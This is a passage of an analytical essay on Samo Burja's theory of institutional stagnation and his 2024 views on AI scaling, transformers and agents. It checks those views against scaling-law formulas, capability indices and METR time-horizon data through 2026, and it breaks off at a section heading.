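# Samo Burja on AI capabilities, timelines and the limits of large language models

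## Who Samo Burja is and how he explains stagnation

Samo Burja is a political scientist who studies why institutions work, decay and disappear, and has lately applied the same ideas to artificial intelligence (AI). Most of his remarks about AI concern whether it is a young science, which can stall for lack of an idea, or an engineering programme that needs only more money and chips. He leans towards science. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Live Players*, a podcast interview from the late summer of 2024, he said he would bet on the company with the best AI scientists over the one with the most computing power. His reasons come from a theory of how societies keep and lose knowledge, which he had developed in essays on Rome, the Bronze Age and the modern factory.

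Burja founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting and research firm, and is the main writer of its paid research series, the Bismarck Brief. In a 2026 podcast interview, The Singularity's *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, he mentioned commissions on the British steel supply chain and on the spread of regulation worldwide. He said the consulting was also a way to pay for the social science he wanted to see. With Erik Torenberg, he has hosted *Live Players*, a weekly podcast named after his term for people who can still do something new, unlike most officials and executives, who repeat what they inherited.

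Burja's method is to do hundreds of case studies. He blames the disappointing record of economics, political science and sociology on the lack of a good research method, and he assumes that human organisations are alike enough to study with one set of tools. He would ask much the same questions about Apple's response to AI as about that of Singapore's trade ministry. The idea underlying his method is what he calls great founder theory, also the title of a book manuscript he has put online. According to this theory, new institutions are the work of a tiny number of designers rather than of mass action. His evidence in *Why Civilizations Collapse*, a 2024 essay for the governance magazine Palladium, is that new organisations and social forms often appear within a single generation, which he thinks is too fast for gradual evolution. The obvious worry is that whoever picks the cases has a lot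 of influence over what they show. Burja thinks history has too many causes to control for, so careful comparison between past societies is the best anyone can do.

Burja's claims are hard to check against events because he works in essays and conversation and rarely sets a date by which he would be wrong. Palladium lists fourteen pieces under his name between May 2019 and May 2024, on subjects that include Botswana, ancient China and the origin of cities. AI comes up in the summaries of only two, both interviews with musicians. He did set a clear deadline in Clearer Thinking's *Why do civilizations collapse?* (2021), a podcast interview in which he offered to bet that within twenty years we would know of at least one permanent settlement more than 20,000 years old. In 2026 he gave a 30% chance that present civilisation reaches the singularity, the point after which AI improves itself faster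 than people can follow, but he set no deadline.

### How a society forgets

Burja's account of stagnation starts from the claim that much of what keeps an institution running is not written down. He calls this hidden knowledge *intellectual dark matter*, a term borrowed from astronomy. Many galaxies have too little visible matter to hold together, so most physicists infer that there is matter they cannot see. Burja argues that institutions would likewise fall apart if public knowledge were all that existed. The hidden knowledge includes lost knowledge, proprietary knowledge such as trade secrets, and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its owner cannot fully put into words.

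Machines depend on this hidden knowledge through what he calls social technology, meaning law, religion, professional norms and the ways people organise work. A car, for example, is built in a factory with perhaps a hundred machines, each at least as hard to make as the car, and those machines came from other factories. He told Clearer Thinking that this chain ends in a small, odd workshop in Germany or Japan that makes fifty or sixty precision tools a year. All along the chain, people have to trust each other and report results honestly, and a manager has to be able to tell a good engineer from a slightly worse one.

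Knowledge can be lost when the people who hold it retire. A founder has to hand on both the power to run an institution and the knowledge of how to run it, and either handover can fail. Burja calls this the succession problem. His modern example is FOGBANK, a classified material used in nuclear weapons. American government staff knew how to make it in the 1980s, but when their successors needed it again, they spent ten years and millions of dollars re-engineering it. His ancient example is Greek science. Archimedes ran experiments and stated exact laws, while Roman authors such as Pliny, in Burja's telling, wrote popular science for Latin readers who had never read the Greek originals. Philosophers of the late empire still had some of the old texts but badly misread them.

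Surviving documents are therefore not much of a safeguard. Burja says a written description of a social practice is at best inspiration for someone trying to rebuild it. A name can also outlive the practice it described, making the loss harder to notice. Medieval Europe kept using a Roman official's title for its dukes, for example, even though the Roman was appointed and the dukes inherited their position. By 2026 Burja had also come to doubt that the documents themselves were safe, because a solar flare or a serious cyberwar could wipe out digital copies everywhere at once, while a censor in 1500 had to hunt for printed copies house by house.

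On this account, nobody raises the alarm because the people who could have noticed are gone. An institute of pottery that had forgotten how to make good pots would be unlikely to announce it. Burja extends the point to statistics in another essay, *The End of Industrial Society* (Palladium, 2021). He writes that wealth could shrink by 1% a year for a century while gross domestic product (GDP) showed growth of 2% a year. After a century at those rates, a society would have about 37% of its original wealth, while its official GDP would be more than seven times the original figure. He cites the Soviet Union as a precedent, whose own measure of output recorded thirty years of solid growth during its era of stagnation.

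This is a fair warning about official numbers, but it also makes the theory very hard to refute, since good growth figures no longer count against it. Burja has called the idea that the Industrial Revolution has already stopped in the West "strikingly hard to defeat", and he seems to mean that as a point in its favour.

Lost knowledge explains decline, but a society stagnates only if something also keeps replacements out. Burja points to old institutions that keep the money and contracts after they stop doing the work. He thinks the contractors NASA relied on for decades held back progress in spaceflight. Engineers who could have built cheaper rockets were available all along, but SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had to manoeuvre hard to win the contracts that made building them worthwhile.

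This is the background to the examples he gave The Singularity. He said that no physical law prevented a nuclear-powered civilisation or delayed Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, until the 2020s, and that Starship could have come forty or fifty years earlier. He grants that AI shows a society still advancing, but otherwise considers the present as stagnant as Bronze Age Egypt, "possibly for the same reasons". He rejects the usual story that people in stagnant societies were too dim to see the value of new things. He may have in mind a point from his essay on collapse, where he writes that the Egyptian state kept accurate measurement of the Nile a secret and that the public had no clear idea how to run the country without the state's experts.

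The lack of a physical obstacle in Burja's examples shows that things could have gone differently, but it doesn't prove his claim that institutions were the reason they didn't. A reactor that physics allows may still produce more expensive electricity than a coal plant, and a reusable rocket in 1980 would have relied on the computers of the time and had far fewer satellites to launch.

### The university as a sorting machine

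The university is the institution that matters most to Burja's view of AI, because it trains the scientists. He traces the modern version to the Prussian research university, which he describes as a shelter for obsessive specialists. The United States adopted the model and extended it to most of the population, other countries did the same, and a degree became a necessary step in a career. Universities now had to sort a whole society into jobs and also protect the few people who might overturn a field. Burja told The Cognitive Revolution that these tasks contradict each other. Sorting favours people who get along with those who judge them, and he even said that the purpose of the educational system is to train "agreeability". He thinks science, however, consists largely of undermining the current approach.

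He offered the point about agreeableness without data, but he had described the sorting in more detail in 2021. He said that American applicants set up a nonprofit for some fashionable cause while still at school, photograph its work and write the story up for the admissions office, which ends up measuring class privilege. He compared this with imperial China, where successive dynasties had to invent a new civil service examination because candidates had learned to pass the old one without acquiring the knowledge it was meant to test. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He suggested rebuilding university admissions from scratch every twenty or thirty years.

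Researchers who get through the sorting then need approval from committees. *Science Needs Sovereigns* (Burja, 2021) describes the professionalisation of science as a way to reduce variance. Set procedures keep out cranks but also the most original people, because a researcher at the frontier is pursuing a hypothesis that no bureaucrat could yet approve. Burja writes that if a bureaucrat could approve it, the field would already be mature. He thinks more funding makes matters worse, because the money goes to those who already have standing and entrenches the existing order. His example is Göbekli Tepe, a monumental site in Turkey some 11,000 years old that upset the accepted history of settled life. The archaeologist Klaus Schmidt spent his life championing it and had more success with the Turkish government than with Western academics.

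Burja's remedy is patronage, in which powerful individuals lend their authority to promising scientists early, before a committee could recognise them. The same essay gives a counterexample: Stalin backed the biologist Trofim Lysenko against Mendelian genetics, which set Soviet genetics back by decades and contributed to famine. Burja accepts that patrons will sometimes choose badly. He replies that they at least have a chance of choosing well, while bureaucracies can only pretend to, but this is a weak answer when a bad choice can contribute to a famine.

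### Are ideas just getting harder to find?

A rival explanation of stagnation doesn't require institutional decay. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies collapse when further investment in complexity brings smaller and smaller returns. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* explains that he counted scientific research as part of that complexity, and that in any useful activity people make the easiest gains first, so later gains take more effort. If that is right, science slows down because the easy discoveries have already been made, and even a perfectly run university would slow down too.

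Burja has a good reply to part of this. A shortage of new ideas can explain why a society stops advancing, but not why it loses knowledge it already had, as happened with FOGBANK. He could also point to SpaceX, which revived an apparently exhausted field without new physics. Other evidence suggests that scientists are not attempting the harder discoveries in the first place. UnHerd (2023) cites work by the University of Chicago biologist Andrey Rzhetsky and his colleagues, who found that the typical strategy for exploring chemical relationships in biomedicine leads to conservative research choices. Michael Lauer, a former deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health, complained to Scientific American that grant applications and administration take up time that scientists should spend on science, and said that people were already warning of this twenty years earlier.

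None of this settles the dispute, because bad incentives would produce cautious research, but sensible people might also do cautious research in a field with little left to find. Separating the two explanations would require comparing fields of similar age under different institutions. Burja's method requires this kind of comparison, but he only begins to make it with his examples. AI fits either explanation. It is a young field with many easy discoveries left, and by his account nearly all of its best researchers have left universities for companies.

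### Language models, training runs and agents

When Burja talks about current AI, he mostly means large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers, trained on text. Given a passage, the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word. A program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Repeating this across trillions of words is a training run, a single computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Further training then enables the network to answer questions and carry out tasks. People in the field call the chips and the calculation they perform "compute".

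Most LLMs have used a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its main component, attention, calculates for each word how much weight to give the other words in view and mixes in information from them accordingly. This lets the model connect "it" at the end of a long sentence to a noun at the start. Burja distinguishes the design from the product, comparing the label "LLM" to "car", which applies whether the vehicle has a combustion engine or an electric motor.

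An AI agent is a model running in a loop. The model writes a next step, such as a web search or a piece of code, and ordinary software carries it out. The result is added to the model's input, and the model writes the following step. An agent may therefore base its next fifty steps on a mistake that would have led to only one bad answer from a chatbot.

Burja has applied his theory of stagnation to AI in more than one way. In 2021, while describing how an industrial society might decline, he told Clearer Thinking that recent advances in machine learning all depended on massive amounts of compute, that algorithms had progressed much more slowly than computation, and that the advances would go away if compute became expensive. This is close to the engineering view of AI that he argued against in 2024.

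## His 2024 doubts about scaling and the transformer

By 2024 Burja no longer treated machine learning as mainly a matter of buying more computation. In his Cognitive Revolution interview, released on 4 September 2024, he told the host, Nathan Labenz, that AI engineering had long ago moved ahead of the theory. He compared AI with supersonic aircraft, whose designers can rely on physics that he reckons is 80 to 90% settled. Large language models have no comparable theory, so companies train a bigger one and then find out what it can do.

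He therefore regards every very large training run as a scientific experiment, and said it was as if people had built dozens of Large Hadron Colliders. He had interviewed the best AI scientists he could find, and they disagreed with each other. Without understanding why bigger models get better, nobody can promise that they will keep doing so, and he thought progress could meet a scientific barrier at any point. He allowed that the training runs might eventually produce enough data for a proper theory.

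Burja criticized the idea that AI has its own version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his account, Intel could treat Moore's law as a business plan because people more or less understood the physics of semiconductors. He thinks scaling enthusiasts adopted the same confidence without an equivalent physics to support it. Moore's law was also only an observed trend, and physics never guaranteed its pace. Still, chip engineers could calculate a good deal about a smaller transistor before building it, and AI companies can't do this for the abilities of a larger model. They can forecast the model's prediction error fairly well, which scaling laws describe.

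### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers measure prediction error with the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The loss for this token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate", and the loss for the test text is the average over all its tokens. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69.

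In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, and his colleagues reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited training text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from finished runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula also relates loss to compute.

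The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published values fitted them badly. The software that searched for the best values had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

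The table below applies these to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result. If ten times the compute is split equally between model size (N) and data (D), each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.16.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
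| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, which raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. The second adds ten times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by only 0.035. Burja's remark to Labenz that "we're not seeing huge improvements in output for improvements in compute" roughly matches what the formula predicts.

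His other evidence was that companies had learned to get the same outputs from less compute, which he said people weren't predicting six months earlier. This doesn't contradict a scaling law either, because the constants describe one recipe of data and methods. If a better recipe cuts A and B by a third, the 70-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of about 1.922, almost exactly what ten times the compute would have achieved under the old recipe. Ten times more compute would still remove about a third of the remaining gap above E, so the curve moves down but keeps its shape.

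Savings of this kind predate 2024. With the same compute, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, because it had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another saving. Developers deliberately train far beyond Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

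A large run would depart from the law if its loss came out well above the curve fitted to smaller runs with the same training recipe. Burja didn't name such a run. His argument is stronger if he means that these laws are less solid than the word "law" suggests. For ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice about two years later, but some of their own constants were faulty and went uncorrected for another two years. The formula doesn't explain why a and b have the values they do, so it can't guarantee that the curve continues beyond the runs used to fit it.

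The general shape of the 2022 formula has held up better than its numbers. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation in loss in several large sets of training runs, though a revised formula usually fits better.

### From prediction error to ability

Burja could have made the stronger objection that a forecast of the loss is little help in predicting what a model will be able to do. The loss is an average over a lot of text, so a small drop could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a new skill that matters in one sentence out of a thousand.

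The best evidence for this objection comes from Kaplan himself, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures after OpenAI had published its own. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. Developers measure the loss before that stage, so the loss doesn't reflect the gains from it.

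Anthropic's index is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. The index uses item response theory, a technique from exam design. Each test has a difficulty and each model has an ability, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between them. Fitting all the results together puts tests and models on a single scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, notes that a model's score can be estimated from any subset of the tests, so nobody has to run every model on every test.

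On this measure, Burja's doubts were badly timed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the interview. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, eight days after the interview came out. Reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the index with three other measures and found that progress had sped up on three of the four. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models.

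The acceleration may be narrower than it looks. The three measures that show it lean heavily on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Lewis (2026) also cautions in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. Ten points at the top of the index may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten points in the middle, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how Epoch AI built the scale.

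Even so, it's hard to find a barrier in these numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released shortly before the interview, scores 130 on the company's index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives a score of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by December 2026. It gives 186.3 for an unreleased model from November.

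The loss figures support Burja's doubts better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then dropped sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Burja may therefore have been speaking during a real lull in the first stage of training, and progress in the second stage may have hidden it.

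OpenAI's chart is inconclusive. As Raschka notes, it plots loss without showing how much compute each model used, so a flat stretch could mean that extra compute had stopped helping or that OpenAI was using it for something else. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape comes partly from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits its test text was small.

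Burja's remark about the lack of consensus still applies. Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree about why OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 without a matching speedup in measured abilities. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Scientists or compute

Burja reasons that if AI is an unsettled science, the scientists who might settle it should matter more than compute. He would still keep a table of who has how much compute and update it every six months. He asked Labenz to imagine a world where it is easy to raise money for particle accelerators and experimental physicists, but hard to support theoretical physicists for long enough to develop their ideas. He thinks physics would soon stall in that world, and that AI is in a similar position.

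Burja uses "scientist" to mean someone with a deep passion for the subject who is "not easily confused by marketing or social pressure", such as Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, or Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He doesn't count software engineers or data scientists. He says commerce works against scientists in his sense because it rewards people for talking up the current approach. He also thinks a mathematician who works on AI out of fear of it may become a very good engineer but only a middling scientist, because curiosity is what leads people to the truth.

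Burja thinks someone could list about 90% of the researchers likely to overturn the current paradigm and count how many work at each company. He didn't use his own examples to rank the companies, so the bet is hard to score. He also conceded that a company's survival depends on money. He expected most AI companies to fold within a few years, while Google could build "pyramids of compute" and remain one of the most profitable companies in the world.

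Kaplan's statement of December 2026 partly supports Burja. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, so training compute is a much poorer guide to ability than loss. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single training run. The largest Claude models may well have used more, judging by Vladimir Nesov's reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

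But Kaplan also says that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it for generating training data, for reinforcement learning and for experiments to find out which ideas work, and the figure for a single run leaves out all the experiments that led up to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where the labour can come from people or AI. In this model, a company with twice the research labour of another but half the compute advances only about 7% faster (2^0.55 × 0.5^0.45 ≈ 1.07).

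Burja could fairly reply that the model treats labour as uniform, whereas he argues that a few people are worth more than any number of ordinary researchers. But "better algorithms" includes a lot of work that he would call engineering. Raschka expects some of the coming gains to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much computer code to include in the training text. Kaplan's figures show that ideas can substitute for compute in a training run, but not that the ideas came from the sort of scientist Burja has in mind.

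### Did ChatGPT slow the science down?

Burja told Labenz that his "spiciest take" was that AI theory would be further along if ChatGPT had flopped. Two or three different choices in the interface design might have been enough, he said, for the public to ignore it while experts and some top programmers got excited. OpenAI at first gave the best researchers it could find something like academic tenure, and they mostly published papers. In his view, ChatGPT's success ended that arrangement and split up the "dream team", and nobody could recreate it now that there is so much money around. He mentioned the departures of Sutskever and Dario Amodei.

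The dates fit only Sutskever's departure. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Sutskever left in May 2024, six months after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. ChatGPT had raised the stakes of that quarrel, but we can only guess whether Sutskever and Altman would otherwise have kept working together.

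Burja has a better case on publication. OpenAI left the model's size, design and training data out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, and gave competition as one of the reasons. He would expect this once a research group has a product to defend.

Some of the early papers started the race for compute, though his story also assumes that they pointed away from it. The 2020 paper on scaling laws, which Amodei and Kaplan co-wrote, gave the whole industry a reason to build larger models. If the team had stayed together, it might well have carried on scaling.

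### A periodic table of intelligence

Labenz and Burja agreed that the transformer would not be the final architecture in AI. Burja said he was certain that the demand for generated text would lead to "architectural revolutions". He also suggested that there may be many kinds of intelligence, each a different process with its own strengths and weaknesses, and that people will one day arrange them in something like a periodic table. He gave the failure of early AI agents as an example of a weakness nobody had expected.

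In this picture human intelligence is like hydrogen, just the first element to appear. Burja accepts that psychological evidence points to a single general ability in people, but he thinks we have wrongly assumed from this that intelligence must be one thing everywhere. He would count even the Turing machine, the abstract model of a computer from the 1930s, as a separate kind.

His main evidence was that diffusion models, not transformers, were generating all the images. If transformers are a fully general intelligence, he asked, why are they so much worse at pictures? He was comparing a method of generating output with a network design. In diffusion, a network learns to remove noise from pictures, and a program then starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until an image appears. That network can be a transformer. OpenAI's video generator Sora and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion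 3, both announced in February 2024, already combined diffusion with transformers.

The methods also overlap in the other direction. In March 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4o an image generator that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Developers can also train text models by diffusion. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post lists this among the ways to make a model's loss look worse without harming its final performance. A weaker version of Burja's point still holds, because different methods have different strengths. But the elements of a periodic table are supposed to be distinct, and developers mix these methods freely.

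Labenz's own forecast was more modest. He expected hybrids that combine attention with other components, such as state space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of it instead of comparing each word with all the others. The leading American companies keep the designs of their best models largely secret, so outsiders can't say how far those models have moved from the 2017 transformer. Judging by models with published designs, Labenz was about right. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Kimi K2 (2025), two large Chinese models, are transformers that send each token through only a small part of the network to save compute. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), three of every four layers replace standard attention with a mechanism that keeps a running summary and uses less compute.

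These changes are substantial but fall short of a revolution. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes the field in almost the opposite way to Burja. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one "much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of data. If Pachocki is right, the variety that Burja noticed lies mostly in what developers build on top of that process. By calling the process "less interpretable", Pachocki concedes Burja's other point, that the people who run these experiments still can't fully explain the results.

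## His 2024 forecasts on agents, superintelligence and growth

In 2024, Burja could only guess at why models improve as they get larger, but he had definite views on what they couldn't yet do and how soon that might change. Several of these views are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

### Agents in a loop

Burja told The Cognitive Revolution that transformers run in a loop "melt down into incoherence" and don't pursue goals. This surprised him, because people twenty or thirty years earlier would have assumed that a machine so good with words could easily direct a robot. He gave the example of AI personal assistants, which he said many start-ups set out to build soon after ChatGPT came out. He said people could use these products like a link for booking meetings, but couldn't work with them as they would with a human executive assistant.

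Part of the trouble is that if an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, its chance of finishing the task is p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

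Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the feasible task ten times longer, although the agent would seem almost the same in a short conversation. Catching mistakes helps in the same way. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five errors does about as well as the agent in the second row. Real agents can do worse because later steps build on earlier mistakes.

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled contractors first attempt most of the tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts is used as the task's length. Agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It describes the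 difficulty of the work rather than the time agents spend on it, which is usually several times shorter than the time people need. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, suggest that compounding errors are only part of the explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Purely random errors would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. GPT-5 probably lacked a skill that some of the tasks required.

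When Burja spoke, the best public models had time horizons of well under half an hour. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the longest was about five hours by January 2026. She had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she thought this far too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

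METR published results from a harder set of tasks in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, had found the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November 2026.

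The lengths are rough, since most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours, though even 17 hours is far longer than the horizons of 2024.

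Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Most of the growth in AI time horizons since Burja's interview has therefore come in that harder range.

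Agents do worse on the work people actually give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them in October 2026 without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Staff may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Results vary a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models.

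In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) asks how long a real task can be if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time. According to Faisal, Naam's answers are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap exists because the figures measure different things. METR's contractors start with little knowledge of the project, so they take longer than the people who normally do such work, and some of the tasks that researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone. But 80% is a lenient standard for Burja's executive assistant, who would soon lose the job for mishandling one request in five.

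Agents can stay on course for much longer when something checks their work. Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had converted the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into a form that a computer can check. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The conversion took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

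A month earlier Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) says that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun a human-led formalization of the same theorem in 2024 with five years of funding.

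A proof checker rejects a faulty step immediately, so agents can't unknowingly build on it. People still have to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend. Both teams also worked from proofs that people had already found. An executive assistant has no equivalent program to flag a tactless email to an important client.

Burja's description of agents was fair for September 2024, and he didn't present it as a permanent limit. Earlier in the interview he had called it a fundamental question whether agents would need "a very different process" or "just a small tweak". The agents of 2026 are still language models run in a loop, with much more reinforcement learning and better tools. So far the evidence suggests that agents needed more than a small tweak, but not a very different process.

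### Interns and consensus

Burja tried generative AI from time to time but didn't make it a big part of his work. It usually gave him the consensus in a field, while in almost all of his research he looks for places where the consensus is wrong. He compared the models to high-school interns and said he might look again when they reached the level of a Harvard intern, though he added that Harvard interns weren't much use to him either. He found that AI could put things into words about as well as he could, but in a recognisable style. As an editor at Palladium, he thought it almost always made other people's writing worse. He had changed his own style so that readers wouldn't mistake his writing for AI output.

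By OpenAI's definition, AI has since moved well beyond the level of a high-school intern. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

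This doesn't quite answer Burja's complaint, which was about originality in social science. Most of his work isn't "well-defined", because much of the effort goes into finding the right question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended questions to dozens of models and found that even models from different companies often produced very similar answers. That is good evidence that his problem with consensus was real and persisted in models later than the ones he had tried.

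METR's update of November 2026 comes closer to testing the judgment he wanted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. One asked models to design AI evaluations that METR could use, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving, however. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to say much about how fast models will improve.

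OpenAI's staff are divided on whether the models have ideas. The Rundown AI reports that those interviewed credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They complained about the agents' research judgment, but one researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. Burja's 2024 verdict looks out of date for gathering material and analysing data. Nobody has produced a test that would settle whether it still holds for finding a flaw in what everyone in a field believes. AI's recent proofs of open mathematical problems are weak evidence on this question because social science has no proof checker.

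### The five-year wager

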